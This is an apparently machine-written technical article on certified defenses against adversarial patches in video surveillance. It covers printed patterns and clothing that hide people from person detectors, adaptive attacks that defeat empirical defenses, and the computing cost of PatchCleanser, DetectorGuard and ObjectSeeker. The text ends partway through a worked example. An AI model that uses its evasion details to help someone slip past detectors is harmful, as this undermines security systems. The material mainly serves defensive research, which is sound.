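# The computing cost of certified patch defenses in large-scale video surveillance

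## How video surveillance finds people, and how a printed pattern interferes

A printed pattern, on clothing or elsewhere in the scene, can make image-recognition software miss a person it would otherwise find. A certified patch defense is an addition to the software that comes with a mathematical proof that, for some people in some images, no pattern within stated limits can do this. Researchers have had such proofs for object detectors since 2021, and a leading method obtains them by running the detector many times on each image. The extra computing hardly matters for a single photograph, but it may determine whether an operator with thousands of cameras running around the clock can afford the defense.

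### One frame through the system

A network camera compresses its video and streams it to software that decodes it into frames. A machine that serves many cameras also gathers frames from several streams into a batch, so that the processor can work on them together. The chip maker NVIDIA offers a toolkit called DeepStream for building such systems. NVIDIA's *DeepStream Reference Application* lists the main components after batching: a primary model that detects objects, secondary models that classify them further, and a tracker that gives each object a lasting ID number.

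The primary model is the person detector. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, write its output as a list of boxes, each made of six values:

b = (x_min, y_min, x_max, y_max, ℓ, c)

The four coordinates fix a rectangle in the image, ℓ is a label such as "person", and c is a confidence score between 0 and 1. The software discards every box that scores below a configurable threshold. In the usual tests, a detector has found a person if a remaining box has the right label and overlaps the person's true position enough. Recall is the share of people the detector finds.

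The tracker links these boxes across frames. The simplest version described in NVIDIA's *Gst-nvtracker* only compares how much the boxes in two consecutive frames overlap. Another adds a motion estimate but still processes no pixels. Neither can work if the detector supplies no boxes. Other trackers use the image, and one of them can keep following an object when detections drop out. This helps when a person disappears behind a pillar for a second, but much less when the detector never found the person.

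*Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) describes a complete system that looks for children in workplace video. A detector locates people and faces in each frame, and a tracker joins the detections into tracks. Two networks then turn the faces and bodies into numerical descriptions. The software compares these to match tracks belonging to the same person, then produces one record per person for a human to review, with doubtful cases flagged. It drops any track visible for less than 3.5 seconds.

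In a security setting, the last step is an alert. The camera manufacturer Axis recommends in *AI in video analytics* (2021) that the software roughly judge how relevant an incident is and leave the response to a human operator.

These steps can run in different places. Axis builds cameras with a deep-learning chip that handles detection, classification and tracking on the device, where the software has the uncompressed picture and doesn't have to wait for a network. A server on the site or in a data centre has more computing power and can serve many cameras, but the video has to be sent to it. Many designs split the work. *Edge Assisted Multi-Camera Vehicle Tracking Framework for Real-Time and Scalable Deployment* (2025) puts detection and tracking on small computers near the cameras and uses a central server to match vehicles between cameras. It also runs the object detector only when triggered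 by a motion detector, which needs less computation. The location matters for defenses because they add work at the detection step, and a small chip in a camera has the least computing power to spare.

### Why a miss at the detector is so costly

The later models examine only the objects that the detector has found and don't search the rest of the frame for people it missed. According to NVIDIA's *GStreamer Plugin Details*, a model in secondary mode operates on objects passed along by earlier components. To save time, it can skip most frames for an object it has already classified, and classify it again only when the object's box has grown by 20% or more. If the detector draws no box around a person, the system produces no face crop to compare, no body description, no track and no alert. The person is still plainly visible in the recording, but nothing prompts anyone to watch it.

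In *DetectorGuard*, Xiang and Mittal (2021) use this dependence to explain why they concentrate on hiding attacks. If a detector mislabels an object, a second classifier can examine the box and correct the label, but it can't do this if the detector produces no box.

A detector that misses a person in one frame may still catch them in another as they walk past the camera. At five analysed frames a second, a person who crosses the view in ten seconds gives the detector fifty chances. A pattern that works in half of the frames leaves about twenty-five detections, which may be plenty for an alert that needs only one. It may be too few for a system that needs a long unbroken track, like the 3.5 seconds in the child labour pipeline, unless appearance matching joins the pieces. Nearly all published success rates count frames or still images, so they don't translate directly into the chance of walking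 past unnoticed.

### The patch hiding attack

A patch hiding attack uses a printed pattern, on a person or in the scene, to make a detector miss someone it would otherwise find. Earlier work had hidden stop signs this way, but stop signs all look alike. People vary in build, clothing and posture, so it was unclear whether one pattern could work on all of them.

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) showed in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* that a printed pattern could hide a person from a detector. They attacked YOLOv2, a fast detector that divides an image into a grid with one cell for every 32 pixels in each direction and predicts five boxes per cell. An image of 416 by 416 pixels yields 13 × 13 × 5 = 845 candidate boxes, but only the few that lie over a person matter for detecting them. If the confidence scores of those few boxes fall below the detection threshold, the detector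 does not report the person.

The researchers digitally pasted patterns onto pedestrians in a standard set of test photographs. They used the detector's own findings on the untouched images as the reference, so recall started at 100% by construction. It fell to 87% with a patch of random noise and to 26% with their best pattern. The result for noise shows that covering part of someone's body prevents some detections whatever the covering looks like, and the design of the pattern accounts for the rest of the drop.

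They also printed the pattern on a board about 40 centimetres square and filmed people holding it. They reported that it "seems to work quite well" but gave no success rate, and the holder had to keep the board in the right position. The pattern did not work well against detectors with a quite different design, such as Faster R-CNN.

Peng (2019) reported that a website was selling T-shirts with the pattern less than a week after the paper came out. He also quoted David Ha, a Google researcher, who objected that the shirt would be useless against any system that didn't run a variant of YOLOv2.

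Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, printed a pattern made with the Thys method on a shirt and filmed people walking in it. Even against YOLOv2, it worked in only 18% of frames, because cloth wrinkles, unlike a board. Their own shirt, designed to account for how cloth moves, worked in 57% of frames against YOLOv2 and 47% against Faster R-CNN. In their digital tests, they counted a frame as a success only if the detector missed the wearer but still found the person in ordinary clothes alongside. This excluded frames where the detector was performing badly in general.

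The shirt worked against YOLOv2 in 64% of frames indoors and 47% outdoors. It lost much of its effect when the wearer stood 30 degrees off the camera's axis, and beyond 7 metres the camera could not capture the pattern clearly. In digital tests, a pattern designed for one of the two detectors worked against the other in only 10% to 13% of frames. The tests also used a fairly high confidence threshold of 0.7, which favours the attacker because a lower threshold would have kept more weak detections.

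Newer patterns have overcome most of the limits on viewing angle. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports that, in a physical test, camouflage-style clothing evaded detection in more than 90% of images at most angles across the full 360 degrees, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. Ha's objection has held up better, because an attacker who doesn't know which detector a site runs still has a harder job than these figures suggest. A site that runs a well-known public model loses much of that protection.

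### What the attacker may do

Any claim that a defense works needs a statement of what it works against. Researchers call this the threat model, and for patches it fixes how many there are and how large, what shape they have and where they may go. Inside the patch the attacker may choose any colours at all. Outside it the image stays as it was. Xiang and colleagues express this in one line:

x′ = x ⊙ r + x″ ⊙ (1 − r)

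Here x is the original image and x″ is any image the attacker chooses. The mask r is 0 inside the patch and 1 elsewhere, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The threat model is a list of permitted masks, for example one for every square that covers 1% of the image.

Xiang and Mittal sort patch locations into three groups. A far-patch is well away from the object, a close-patch is near it, and an over-patch overlaps it. They cite work in which a physical patch hid objects even though it was far from them. A pattern on clothing is an over-patch, usually a large one. Every threat model of this kind also needs an upper limit on patch size, because no detector or human could find a person who is completely covered.

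Many defenses fail against larger patches. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a defense that clearly helped against patches of the size earlier researchers had used. When they made the patch's edges one and a half times as long and designed the pattern with the defense in mind, the defended detector did no better than the undefended one.

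### Tests and proofs

That last experiment was an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defense in use. Adaptive attacks are the main reason researchers began looking for proofs.

Most defenses against patches are empirical, meaning that they are supported only by tests against known attacks. Such tests can overstate how well a defense works, as *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed for two published defenses. Both protect image classifiers, which give a whole image a single label. The first smooths regions where pixel values change sharply, and the second blanks out regions that have an unusually strong influence on the classifier's answer. Under an attack that ignored the defense, with a patch covering about 2% of the image, accuracy was 78% with the first defense and 56% with the second. When the attack took the defense into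 account, accuracy fell to 14% and 13%. Even these attacks were weak, because they could only place patches in the corners of the image.

The smoothing defense had already faced one adaptive attack. Its inventors tried the attack themselves and reported that the defense resisted it, but Chiang and colleagues found another that worked. When researchers try in good faith to break their own defense and fail, they show only that the attacks they tried don't work, and someone may later find one that does.

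An operator wants to know what share of images a system gets right against the most damaging pattern the threat model allows. Nobody can search all patterns, so a test uses the strongest one found so far, and its result can only equal the true share or exceed it. Chiang and colleagues developed a method whose result can be too low but never too high. For each permitted patch position, it computes the full range of outputs that any pixel values in the patch could produce, and it counts an image as safe only if the right answer scores highest throughout that range. A defense with a proof of this kind is called a certified defense, and theirs was the first against patches.

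Earlier certified patch defenses protected classifiers. In 2021, Xiang and Mittal published the first one for object detectors, a system that either detects a certified object or raises an alarm. Xiang and colleagues followed with a system that hides part of the image at a time, runs an ordinary detector on what remains and combines the results. Both papers report certified recall, the share of labelled objects that the defense provably still detects under attack. For the 2021 system, raising an alarm also counts. With a single patch covering 1% of the image and well away from the object, that system could certify only about 30% of the objects in one standard collection and 10% in another.

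Five years later, adaptive attacks still greatly weaken empirical defenses. Zhang and colleagues made a shirt and trousers and photographed two people wearing them from all sides. With no defense, Faster R-CNN missed the wearer in 96% of images. With each of nine empirical defenses, it missed the wearer in between 65% and 98%. The clearest example was a detector trained to resist small disturbances in its input. Clothes designed for the undefended detector fooled this one in only 5% of images, but clothes designed specifically for it did so in 77%. The experiment was narrow, with two wearers and a detector from 2015, but the choice of wearers is unlikely to explain why all nine defenses failed.

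*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine empirical defenses with two certified ones and found that the best empirical defenses easily beat the certified ones against a known attack with a single patch. On YOLOv3, a later version of the same detector family, average precision (a score out of 100 that combines missed people and false detections) was 32 with no defense, 69 with the better certified defense and 87 with the best empirical one. An operator who chooses a certified defense may well get worse protection against the patterns already in circulation. Adaptive attacks can get past many of the empirical defenses, though a few held up fairly well. One of the sturdiest took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for live video. The benchmark also tested patches rather than clothes, and Jedi, another defense that Zheng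 and colleagues rated relatively robust, was among the nine that failed against the shirt and trousers.

An operator can run a certified defense on every analysed frame, which costs many times as much as ordinary detection. The guarantee covers even patterns nobody has designed yet, but only for some of the people in view. Alternatively, the operator can keep the ordinary detector and fix weaknesses as they become known, for instance by retraining it on each published design. This is likely to be much cheaper, but the first person to wear a new pattern may walk past without setting off an alert.

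## Why a proof takes many runs of the model

Certified patch defenses began with image classifiers, which are easier to reason about than detectors. Most of these defenses rest on one fact: if a mask blanks out a region that contains the whole patch, nothing the attacker printed reaches the model. Let m be a mask that is 0 inside the blanked region and 1 elsewhere. When that region contains the patch,

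x′ ⊙ m = x ⊙ m

Once both are masked, the attacked image matches the original pixel for pixel. The model therefore gives the same answer for both, whatever colours the attacker chooses.

The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so they have to try masks in many places, and each mask takes another pass (a complete run of the network on one image). They also don't know which of the resulting answers the attacker couldn't affect. Certified defenses differ mainly in how they deal with this uncertainty.

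Trying every possible position would take far too long. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, point out that a mask of 24 by 24 pixels fits into an image of 224 by 224 in about 40,000 places. They use fewer, larger masks instead. Along one side of the image, a patch of width p always falls entirely within at least one mask if neighbouring masks start s pixels apart and each has a width of

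w = p + s − 1

For a patch 32 pixels wide, which covers 2% of the image, and six mask positions along each side, the formulas in the paper give s = 33 and w = 64. This makes 36 masks, each of which blanks out 8% of the image. With two positions along each side, four masks are enough, but each blanks out a third of the image, and the model is more likely to make a mistake on what remains. The number of masks in this fixed list, called the mask set, largely determines how much computing the defense needs. A larger patch needs larger masks but not more of them, so it reduces accuracy rather than adding computation.

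### Voting over small pieces

Derandomized smoothing, which Levine and Feizi published in 2020, runs the classifier on one small piece of the image at a time, such as a narrow vertical strip, and hides the rest. Each answer counts as one vote, and the label with the most votes wins. A small patch overlaps only some of the pieces, so an attacker can change only those votes.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, set out the margin that this requires. Let Δ be the largest number of strips that any permitted patch can overlap. At worst, the attacker takes Δ votes from the right label and gives them all to one rival, which narrows the gap by 2Δ. The right label is safe if, for every rival,

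v_true > v_rival + 2Δ

Suppose the strips are 20 pixels wide and one starts at each of the image's 224 columns, wrapping round at the edge. A patch 32 pixels wide overlaps up to 32 + 20 − 1 = 51 strips, so the right label must lead by more than 2 × 51 = 102 votes. If one rival has all the other votes, the right label needs at least 164 of the 224.

A tighter method checks each patch position separately and counts only the votes that a patch there could change. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, four of five strips vote "panda" and one votes "cat". A patch over the two rightmost strips leaves "panda" ahead by three to two, because one of those strips already votes "cat". A patch over the two leftmost strips can put "cat" ahead by three to two, so the defense can't certify the image.

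The model runs once for each strip of the image. In *PATCHCURE*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2023) counted about 921 billion arithmetic operations per image for derandomized smoothing. One pass of the underlying network, ResNet-50, takes 4.1 billion, so the total equals about 225 passes. That is consistent with one strip for each of the image's 224 columns.

Accuracy also falls, because each vote uses only a small part of the image. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs with 1,000 labels, derandomized smoothing correctly labeled 44% of unattacked images, compared with 80% for plain ResNet-50. Its certified accuracy, the share of test images that provably get the right label under attack, was only 14% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. In 2022, three methods called Smoothed ViT, ECViT and ViP used vision transformers for the votes. These networks, which cut an image into small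 blocks and relate the blocks to one another, are more accurate on partly hidden images, and certified accuracy rose to between 33% and 42%.

Voting, unlike masking, ranks the labels, which is useful for systems that return a short list of likely ones, such as a shopping app that suggests products from a photo. Older proofs for such lists compared the right label with each rival separately and assumed that every rival could receive all of the attacker's votes. Zhou and colleagues give an example with nine votes for "panda", four for "cat" and four for "dog", and a patch that controls three of the panda votes. Either rival could reach seven votes and beat the remaining six, so the older method can't guarantee that "panda" stays in the top two. Their method, CostCert, counts the votes that both rivals would need to draw level with "panda" at the same time. Each needs two more, four in total,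 and the attacker has only three, so "panda" stays in the top two.

The improvement can be large for big patches. CostCert kept up to 57.3% certified accuracy against a patch 96 pixels wide, while an earlier method's fell to zero. CostCert doesn't reduce the computation needed to run the defense, though, because the model still has to label every piece of the image before the votes can be counted.

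### Raising an alert when masked predictions disagree

Minority Reports, which McCoyd and colleagues published in 2020, masks only one region of the image at a time. In its simplest form, it returns a label if the model gives that label under every mask, and otherwise raises an alert.

The proof assumes that the model gives the right label to every masked version of the original image. After an attack, at least one mask covers the patch, and the model still gives the right label under that mask. The attacker can't make the model give every masked version the same wrong label, so the defense either returns the right label or raises an alert.

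With 36 masks, this takes 36 passes. Xiang and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 74.3% on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the image, far above the voting methods. But the guarantee is weaker, because an alert counts as a success, and an attacker can trigger alerts at will that someone then has to deal with. The defense can certify an image only if every masked version gets the right label, and an unattacked image must meet the same condition to get a correct answer without an alert. On the remaining 26% of ordinary images, the defense either gives a wrong label or raises an alert. The undefended transformer in the same comparison was wrong on 16%.

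In *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried to extend the proof to images where the model mislabels some masked versions. They noticed that the model usually has low confidence in those wrong labels. Their method, HiCert, raises an alert if the model labels any masked version differently from the whole image, or if its confidence on any masked version falls below a threshold.

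To evade the simple rule, the attacker has to put the patch where the mask that covers it already led to a wrong label. Because the mask covers the patch, that masked version is the same before and after the attack. If the model had low confidence in its label for that version before the attack, it still does afterward, and HiCert raises an alert. With a patch covering 2% of the image, this reduced the gap between ordinary and certified accuracy on ImageNet from ViP's 9.1 percentage points to 0.1.

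HiCert needs no more masked passes than the simple rule. However, it raises an alert on any unattacked image where a mask merely leaves the model with low confidence, and at the highest threshold it raises one on every image. Zhou and colleagues accept extra alerts in exchange for safety. That may suit a checkpoint where a guard can look again, but it is harder to justify across thousands of cameras, where even a small false alert rate produces many alerts.

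### Recovering the right label with two masks

PatchCleanser always returns a label and never raises an alert. It uses the same kind of mask set in up to two rounds:

1. Run the model under each of the 36 masks. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label differs from the majority. Keep that mask in place, add each of the 36 masks in turn, and run the model again. If all these labels agree, return that label.
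3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label from the first round.

The second round is necessary because neither the majority label nor the minority label is reliable. Most masks miss the patch, so the attacker may control most of the labels, and only one or two masks may produce the correct one. But if the defense always chose the minority label, an attacker could design a patch that made a single mask produce a wrong label.

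For the proof, suppose that the model labels the original image correctly under every possible pair of masks from the set. (The pairs include each mask taken twice, which is the same as using it once.) Whatever the attacker puts in the patch, at least one mask covers it. A wrong label could come out of any of the three steps, but each leads to a contradiction:

- A wrong label at step 1 would need all 36 masks to agree on it. The mask that covers the patch gives the right label.
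- A wrong label at step 2 would need all 36 second masks to agree on it. One of them covers the patch, and with the patch gone the model gives the right label, which breaks the agreement.
- A wrong label at step 3 means that the majority was wrong, so the mask that covers the patch was in the minority. With the patch already gone, every second mask leaves the right label in place. All 36 labels agree, and the defense would have returned the right label at step 2.

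This argument holds regardless of what the patch looks like or how much the attacker knows. Its assumption about pairs is hard to meet, because two masks can together hide 16% of the image and a mistake on any one pair makes the proof fail. Small objects are particularly hard to certify, since a mask may cover them completely.

Xiang and colleagues report that PatchCleanser with a vision transformer labelled 83.9% of unattacked ImageNet images correctly, against 84.8% for the transformer alone. Its certified accuracy was 62.1% for a patch covering 2% of the image and 20.5% for one covering a quarter of it. On an easier task with only ten labels, certified accuracy for the 2% patch was much higher, at 96.4%.

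An image without a proof may still withstand an attack. When the researchers attacked 1,000 ImageNet images with patterns designed against the undefended transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 69.9% correctly, while the proof covered 63.6%. The undefended model got none right. A pattern designed against PatchCleanser itself might have lowered the 69.9%, but not below 63.6%.

### Counting the passes

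PatchCleanser with 36 masks runs the model 36 times when all the first-round predictions agree. Each mask that gives a minority prediction can add another 36 runs, so one such mask brings the total to 72. In the worst case, 35 masks go to the second round and the total reaches 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296.

An attacker could exploit this with a pattern that scatters the labels, which would make the defense much slower on the frames where it appears, even if it never produced a wrong answer. At the speed of the undefended transformer in the *PATCHCURE* tests, 1,296 passes would take nearly seven seconds. A variant of PatchCleanser limits the total to 71 passes by testing two disagreeing masks together in a single pass and discarding one based on the result. Its certified accuracy is the same, but it makes slightly more mistakes on unattacked images.

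Certification is a separate job that checks whether the proof covers an image. The researchers run the model on the image under every pair of masks and compare each label with the true one. The order of the masks doesn't matter, so 36 masks give 666 combinations. ImageNet's 50,000 test images would need about 33 million passes, which would take roughly two days on one graphics card at the same speed. But the researchers do this once for each model and mask set, not on every frame.

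An operator can't certify live video in this way, because nobody has supplied the true label. The operator can use certified accuracy to estimate how often the defense will hold on similar images, but not to determine whether the proof covers the current frame.

The number of passes also depends on the threat model. Against two patches, PatchCleanser must try every pair of masks in its first round, so 36 masks require 630 passes in that round alone. Certification has to cover combinations of four masks. With two patches that each covered 1% of the image, PatchCleanser certified 45.8% of a sample of ImageNet images, compared with 63.2% for a single patch covering 2%. Allowing any rectangle that covers 1% of the image, instead of only a square, required masks for six different shapes and reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. A guarantee against more kinds of attack is therefore likely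 to require more computation and to hold for fewer images.

### Measured speeds

Pass counts are only a rough guide to running time, because processors handle some work more efficiently than others. The *PATCHCURE* paper compares many defenses on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, a common workstation graphics card, using ImageNet photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and a patch covering 2% of the image. Each slowdown factor below is the undefended network's speed divided by the defended network's speed. The defenses below use ViT-B, a vision transformer, except derandomized smoothing, which uses ResNet-50. Undefended, ResNet-50 processes 295.5 images a second.

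| Method | Images per second | Cost multiplier | Accuracy without attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, undefended | 191.7 | 1 | 83.7% | 0% |
| PatchCleanser, most robust setting | 2.1 | 91 | 82.5% | 61.1% |
| PatchCleanser, faster setting | 12.5 | 15 | 82.0% | 55.1% |
| ECViT | 2.25 | 85 | 78.6% | 41.7% |
| ViP, most robust setting | 0.8 | 240 | 75.8% | 40.4% |
| ViP, faster setting | 7.7 | 25 | 75.3% | 38.3% |
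| Smoothed ViT, most robust setting | 0.8 | 240 | 73.2% | 38.2% |
| Smoothed ViT, faster setting | 20.5 | 9 | 67.3% | 33.0% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 1.5 | 197 | 44.4% | 14.0% |
| Minority Reports (alerts count as successes) | 2.5 | 77 | 74.3% | 74.3% |

Among the methods that recover the right label, PatchCleanser's faster setting has a higher certified accuracy than any of the voting methods, and only the faster setting of Smoothed ViT runs more quickly. Raising PatchCleanser's certified accuracy by the last six points, from 55.1% to 61.1%, takes about six times as much computing.

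The multiplier of 91 depends partly on how fully the undefended model uses the processor. With one image at a time, ViT-B processed 113.4 images a second and PatchCleanser processed 2.0, a multiplier of 57. Batches of four raised the undefended model's speed to about 191 images a second but barely increased PatchCleanser's, presumably because its many masked copies already used the processor's full capacity. Servers that handle many cameras also process images in batches, so 91 is probably the better estimate for them.

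The original PatchCleanser paper reports a smaller overhead. On an older graphics card, processing one image at a time, the transformer took 16.7 milliseconds without the defense and 672 milliseconds with 36 masks, about 40 times as long. This is close to the 36 passes needed when all the first-round predictions agree. With four masks, the time fell to 79 milliseconds, less than five times the undefended figure, but certified accuracy dropped to 44%. In the later tests, PatchCleanser's most robust setting used 68 times as many arithmetic operations as one pass. If the mask set again had 36 masks, many images must have gone to a second round. A model that performs poorly on masked images therefore needs more computation to defend and is harder to certify.

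Extra graphics cards can run the masked copies at the same time and shorten the wait for each image. But they don't reduce the total work, and an operator with a full load of cameras pays for all of it.

A proof is possible with a single pass of the model. PatchGuard, an earlier defense by Xiang and others, uses a network whose internal features have small receptive fields, meaning that each depends on only a small part of the image. A patch can then corrupt only a few features, which the defense can discount. PatchGuard handled 177.4 images a second in the same tests, but it labelled only 54.6% of unattacked images correctly and certified 26.0%. Keeping the accuracy of a strong ordinary model takes many passes. PatchCURE combines small receptive fields with masking to reduce the computation needed.

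### From one label to several

A surveillance frame rarely has a single right label. It may show two people, a car and a dog, and the operator mainly wants to know whether "person" is one of the labels. *PatchDEMUX* (Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, 2025) extends certified defenses to classifiers that return several labels. It treats each label as a separate yes-or-no question and applies PatchCleanser to each one.

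One pass on a masked image gives predictions for every label, so the defense can share passes between labels. Running it separately for each label would multiply the computation by the number of labels, which is 80 in Jacob and colleagues' main test. They write that the running time in practice is effectively that of the single-label defense. There may still be some extra computation, since 80 labels give more chances for a disagreement that starts a second round.

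They also found a way to prove more without extra passes on live images. Suppose a patch in the bottom left corner could hide a dog and a bicycle, while only a patch near the top could hide the people. None of the three labels can be guaranteed on its own, but a single patch can't be in both places, so at least one label must survive. Counting this way raised the certified average precision on COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, from 41.8 to 44.9.

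Without an attack, the defended model scored 85.3 on COCO and the undefended one 91.1. The certified score is about half of that, partly because a mask can easily hide the many small objects in COCO. Cutting the number of masks from 36 to 16 removed more than half of the first-round passes but lowered the scores by at most two points.

A certified "person" label would show the operator that someone is in the frame, but not where they are or how many people there are. A patch that hid one person in a crowd would leave the label unchanged. The tracker needs a box around each person, so the proof has to cover the boxes as well. ObjectSeeker, the masking defense for detectors, is designed to provide such a proof.

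## Certified person detection, step by step

An image classifier gives one label, so a defense can check whether the labels from many masked copies of an image agree. A person detector returns a list of boxes, and masks change that list even when nobody is attacking. In a frame with three people, a mask over one of them leaves two boxes, while a mask over someone's left side may leave three boxes, one of them too narrow. PatchCleanser's first test requires every masked copy to give the same answer, so it would almost never succeed on a detector's output. If a box is missing, either a patch or the mask itself may have hidden the person.

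A detector's last step, non-maximum suppression, adds another difficulty. It thins out the boxes the network proposes, which far outnumber the objects and often include several for the same person. As Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, it discards boxes below the confidence threshold, as well as any box that overlaps heavily with a kept box that has the same label and higher confidence. A patch can therefore remove a good box without lowering its score, by raising the score of a badly placed box nearby.

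The first certified patch defense calculated the full range of outputs that a patch might cause in a classifier, but doing this for detectors is impractical. Liu and colleagues write that even a basic calculation of this kind may take more than 5,000 GB of memory for a YOLO network with images of 640 by 640 pixels. Existing tools for exact proofs about detectors handle only networks with a few layers.

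The two certified defenses for detectors avoid this calculation. DetectorGuard adds a second network whose worst case is easy to work out, while ObjectSeeker changes only the images the detector receives.

### DetectorGuard: checking for missed objects

Xiang and Mittal's DetectorGuard lets an ordinary detector draw the boxes and uses a certified classifier only to look for objects that the detector missed. The certified classifiers available in 2021 were much less accurate than ordinary ones. If one were used alone to detect objects at every position in the image, its errors would add up. DetectorGuard's usual setting has 1,681 positions per image, so an error rate of only 1% would produce about 17 mistakes per frame.

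The classifier is built on BagNet, a network whose receptive fields are only 33 pixels wide. BagNet turns an image of 416 by 416 pixels into a grid of 48 by 48 cells, each with a score for every type of object. DetectorGuard slides a window of 8 by 8 cells over this grid. It combines the scores within each window, counting negative scores as zero, and adds the result to every cell in the window. It then marks each cell whose highest object score exceeds a threshold. The marked cells form an objectness map, which shows where objects seem to be without identifying them.

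DetectorGuard compares this map with the detector's boxes:

- If a box covers some marked cells, the two agree, and DetectorGuard keeps the box.
- If a box covers no marked cells, DetectorGuard still keeps it, because the classifier often misses real objects.
- If a dense cluster of marked cells has no box over it, DetectorGuard raises an alert and returns no boxes for that image.

Such a weak classifier can be useful because of the second rule. Missing an object doesn't change the output, and neither does confusing a dog with a cat, because the map has no labels. The classifier does harm only when it marks a solid patch of background, which triggers a false alert. In tests without an attack, average precision stayed within one percentage point of the detector's own.

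The proof relies on the small receptive fields. A patch of width p can affect at most this many cells along each side of the grid, where r is the width of the receptive field and s is the distance between neighbouring fields:

⌈(p + r − 1) / s⌉

For a patch 32 pixels wide and fields 8 pixels apart, this gives (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8, so the patch can corrupt at most 8 × 8 = 64 of the 2,304 cells. Since negative scores count as zero, an attacker trying to hide an object can at most reduce all the scores in those cells to zero.

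To certify a person, the researchers first check that DetectorGuard detects the person when there is no attack. For each permitted patch position, they then set the scores that the patch could affect to zero and check whether a dense cluster remains inside the person's box. If one remains for every position, no permitted patch can clear that part of the map. If the attacker stops the detector from drawing a box over the cluster, the cluster triggers an alert. If the detector does draw a box over it, the system has detected at least part of the person.

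But that box may have the wrong label. If a pattern makes the detector label a person as a potted plant, the box still accounts for the cluster and prevents the alert, and software that tracks only people would ignore it. A second classifier that examines each box could catch this error, and a detector trained to find only people wouldn't make it.

DetectorGuard limits its computation by running BagNet once per image and reusing the resulting grid for all 1,681 windows. On VOC, a standard photo collection with 20 types of object, the YOLOv4 detector took 54.0 milliseconds per image, the objectness map took 48.5 and the comparison took 0.2. The total on one graphics card is 102.7 milliseconds, or 1.9 times the detector alone. Across three image collections and two detectors, the total ranges from 1.6 to 2.2 times the detector alone. With two cards, the detector and BagNet can run side by side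 and finish in about the time of the detector alone, but the total computation stays the same.

The slowdown of about two times depends on the detector's speed, because BagNet takes roughly the same time whatever detector it accompanies. If the detector needed only 10 milliseconds and BagNet's map took 48.5, the total would be nearly six times what the detector takes alone.

### ObjectSeeker: masking half the image at a time

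ObjectSeeker, released in 2022 and published in 2023, has no second network and returns to masks. Xiang and colleagues draw k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal lines across the image. Each line divides the image in two, and ObjectSeeker blanks out first one part and then the other. In an image of width W, the vertical lines are at

x = t × ⌈W / (k + 1)⌉, for t = 1, 2, ..., k

The horizontal lines follow the same formula, with height in place of width. The researchers call the two parts "halves", although a line near the edge cuts off only a narrow strip. Each of the 2k lines has two masks, which gives 4k masked copies. The detector runs on each copy and once on the unmasked image, for a total of 4k + 1 passes.

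ObjectSeeker's masks, unlike PatchCleanser's, work for a patch of any size or shape, as long as at least one line doesn't cross it. The whole patch then lies on one side of that line, and one of the two masks covers it. An operator can therefore install the defense without guessing the size or shape of an attacker's patch. The patch size matters only when researchers calculate which objects the proof covers.

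The harder part is to combine the results, because the same person may appear in dozens of the masked copies, sometimes whole and sometimes in part. ObjectSeeker does this in five steps:

1. Run the detector on every masked copy and collect the boxes (the masked boxes).
2. Run it on the unmasked image (the base boxes).
3. Discard a masked box if more than 60% of its area lies inside a base box with the same label.
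4. Group the remaining masked boxes that largely contain one another, and merge each group into one box.
5. Return the base boxes and the merged boxes.

Step 3 uses a measure called intersection over area:

IoA(b_m, b_b) = |b_m ∩ b_b| / |b_m|

Here b_m is the masked box, b_b is the base box, and the bars mean area. The usual measure of overlap, intersection over union, divides by the total area the two boxes cover, so it understates the match when a mask hides part of a person. If a mask leaves only the left half of a person visible, the masked box is half the size of the base box and intersection over union is 0.5. Intersection over area is 1, because the masked box lies entirely inside the base box.

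On an ordinary frame, nearly all of the masked boxes duplicate base boxes. Steps 3 and 4 remove these duplicates, which would otherwise ruin the results, so the output is almost the same as the plain detector's. In the tests, average precision fell by about one point.

ObjectSeeker also uses a higher confidence threshold for boxes detected in masked copies of the image. In one tested setting, the threshold is 0.5 for the unmasked image and 0.9 for masked copies. This helps because a false detection in any one of the many masked copies is enough to add a box to the output.

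This last feature is the main difference from the voting and agreement rules used for classifiers. Controlling most of the copies isn't enough for a hiding attack to remove a person from the output. The drawback is that a pattern designed to make the detector report imaginary people needs to succeed in only one copy, and ObjectSeeker's proof doesn't cover that kind of attack.

### One person and one patch

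In this example, an image is 1,100 pixels wide and 660 high, with ten vertical lines 100 pixels apart and ten horizontal lines 60 pixels apart. A person occupies a box from 400 to 600 pixels across and from 120 to 600 pixels down, an area of 96,000 pixels. A printed square on their chest is 85 pixels wide and covers 1% of the image, extending from 460 to 545 across and from 220 to 305 down. The detector finds nobody in the unmasked image.

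The vertical lines don't help, because the line at 500 crosses the patch and the next ones, at 400 and 600, run along the edges of the person. Any mask that covers the patch from the side therefore also covers the whole person.

The horizontal lines are more useful. The line at 300 cuts through the patch, but the one at 360 passes below it. Blanking out everything above 360 therefore removes the patch and leaves the lower half of the person visible to ObjectSeeker's detector. Suppose the detector recognises a person there and draws a slightly wide box, from 390 to 610 across and from 360 to 600 down. No base box overlaps it, so it stays in the output.

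The attacker can't change this box, because the detector never sees the patch in that copy. They can still control the unmasked image and many of the other copies, so they might try to get the box discarded in step 3. To do that, they need a base box labelled "person" that covers more than 60% of the masked box.

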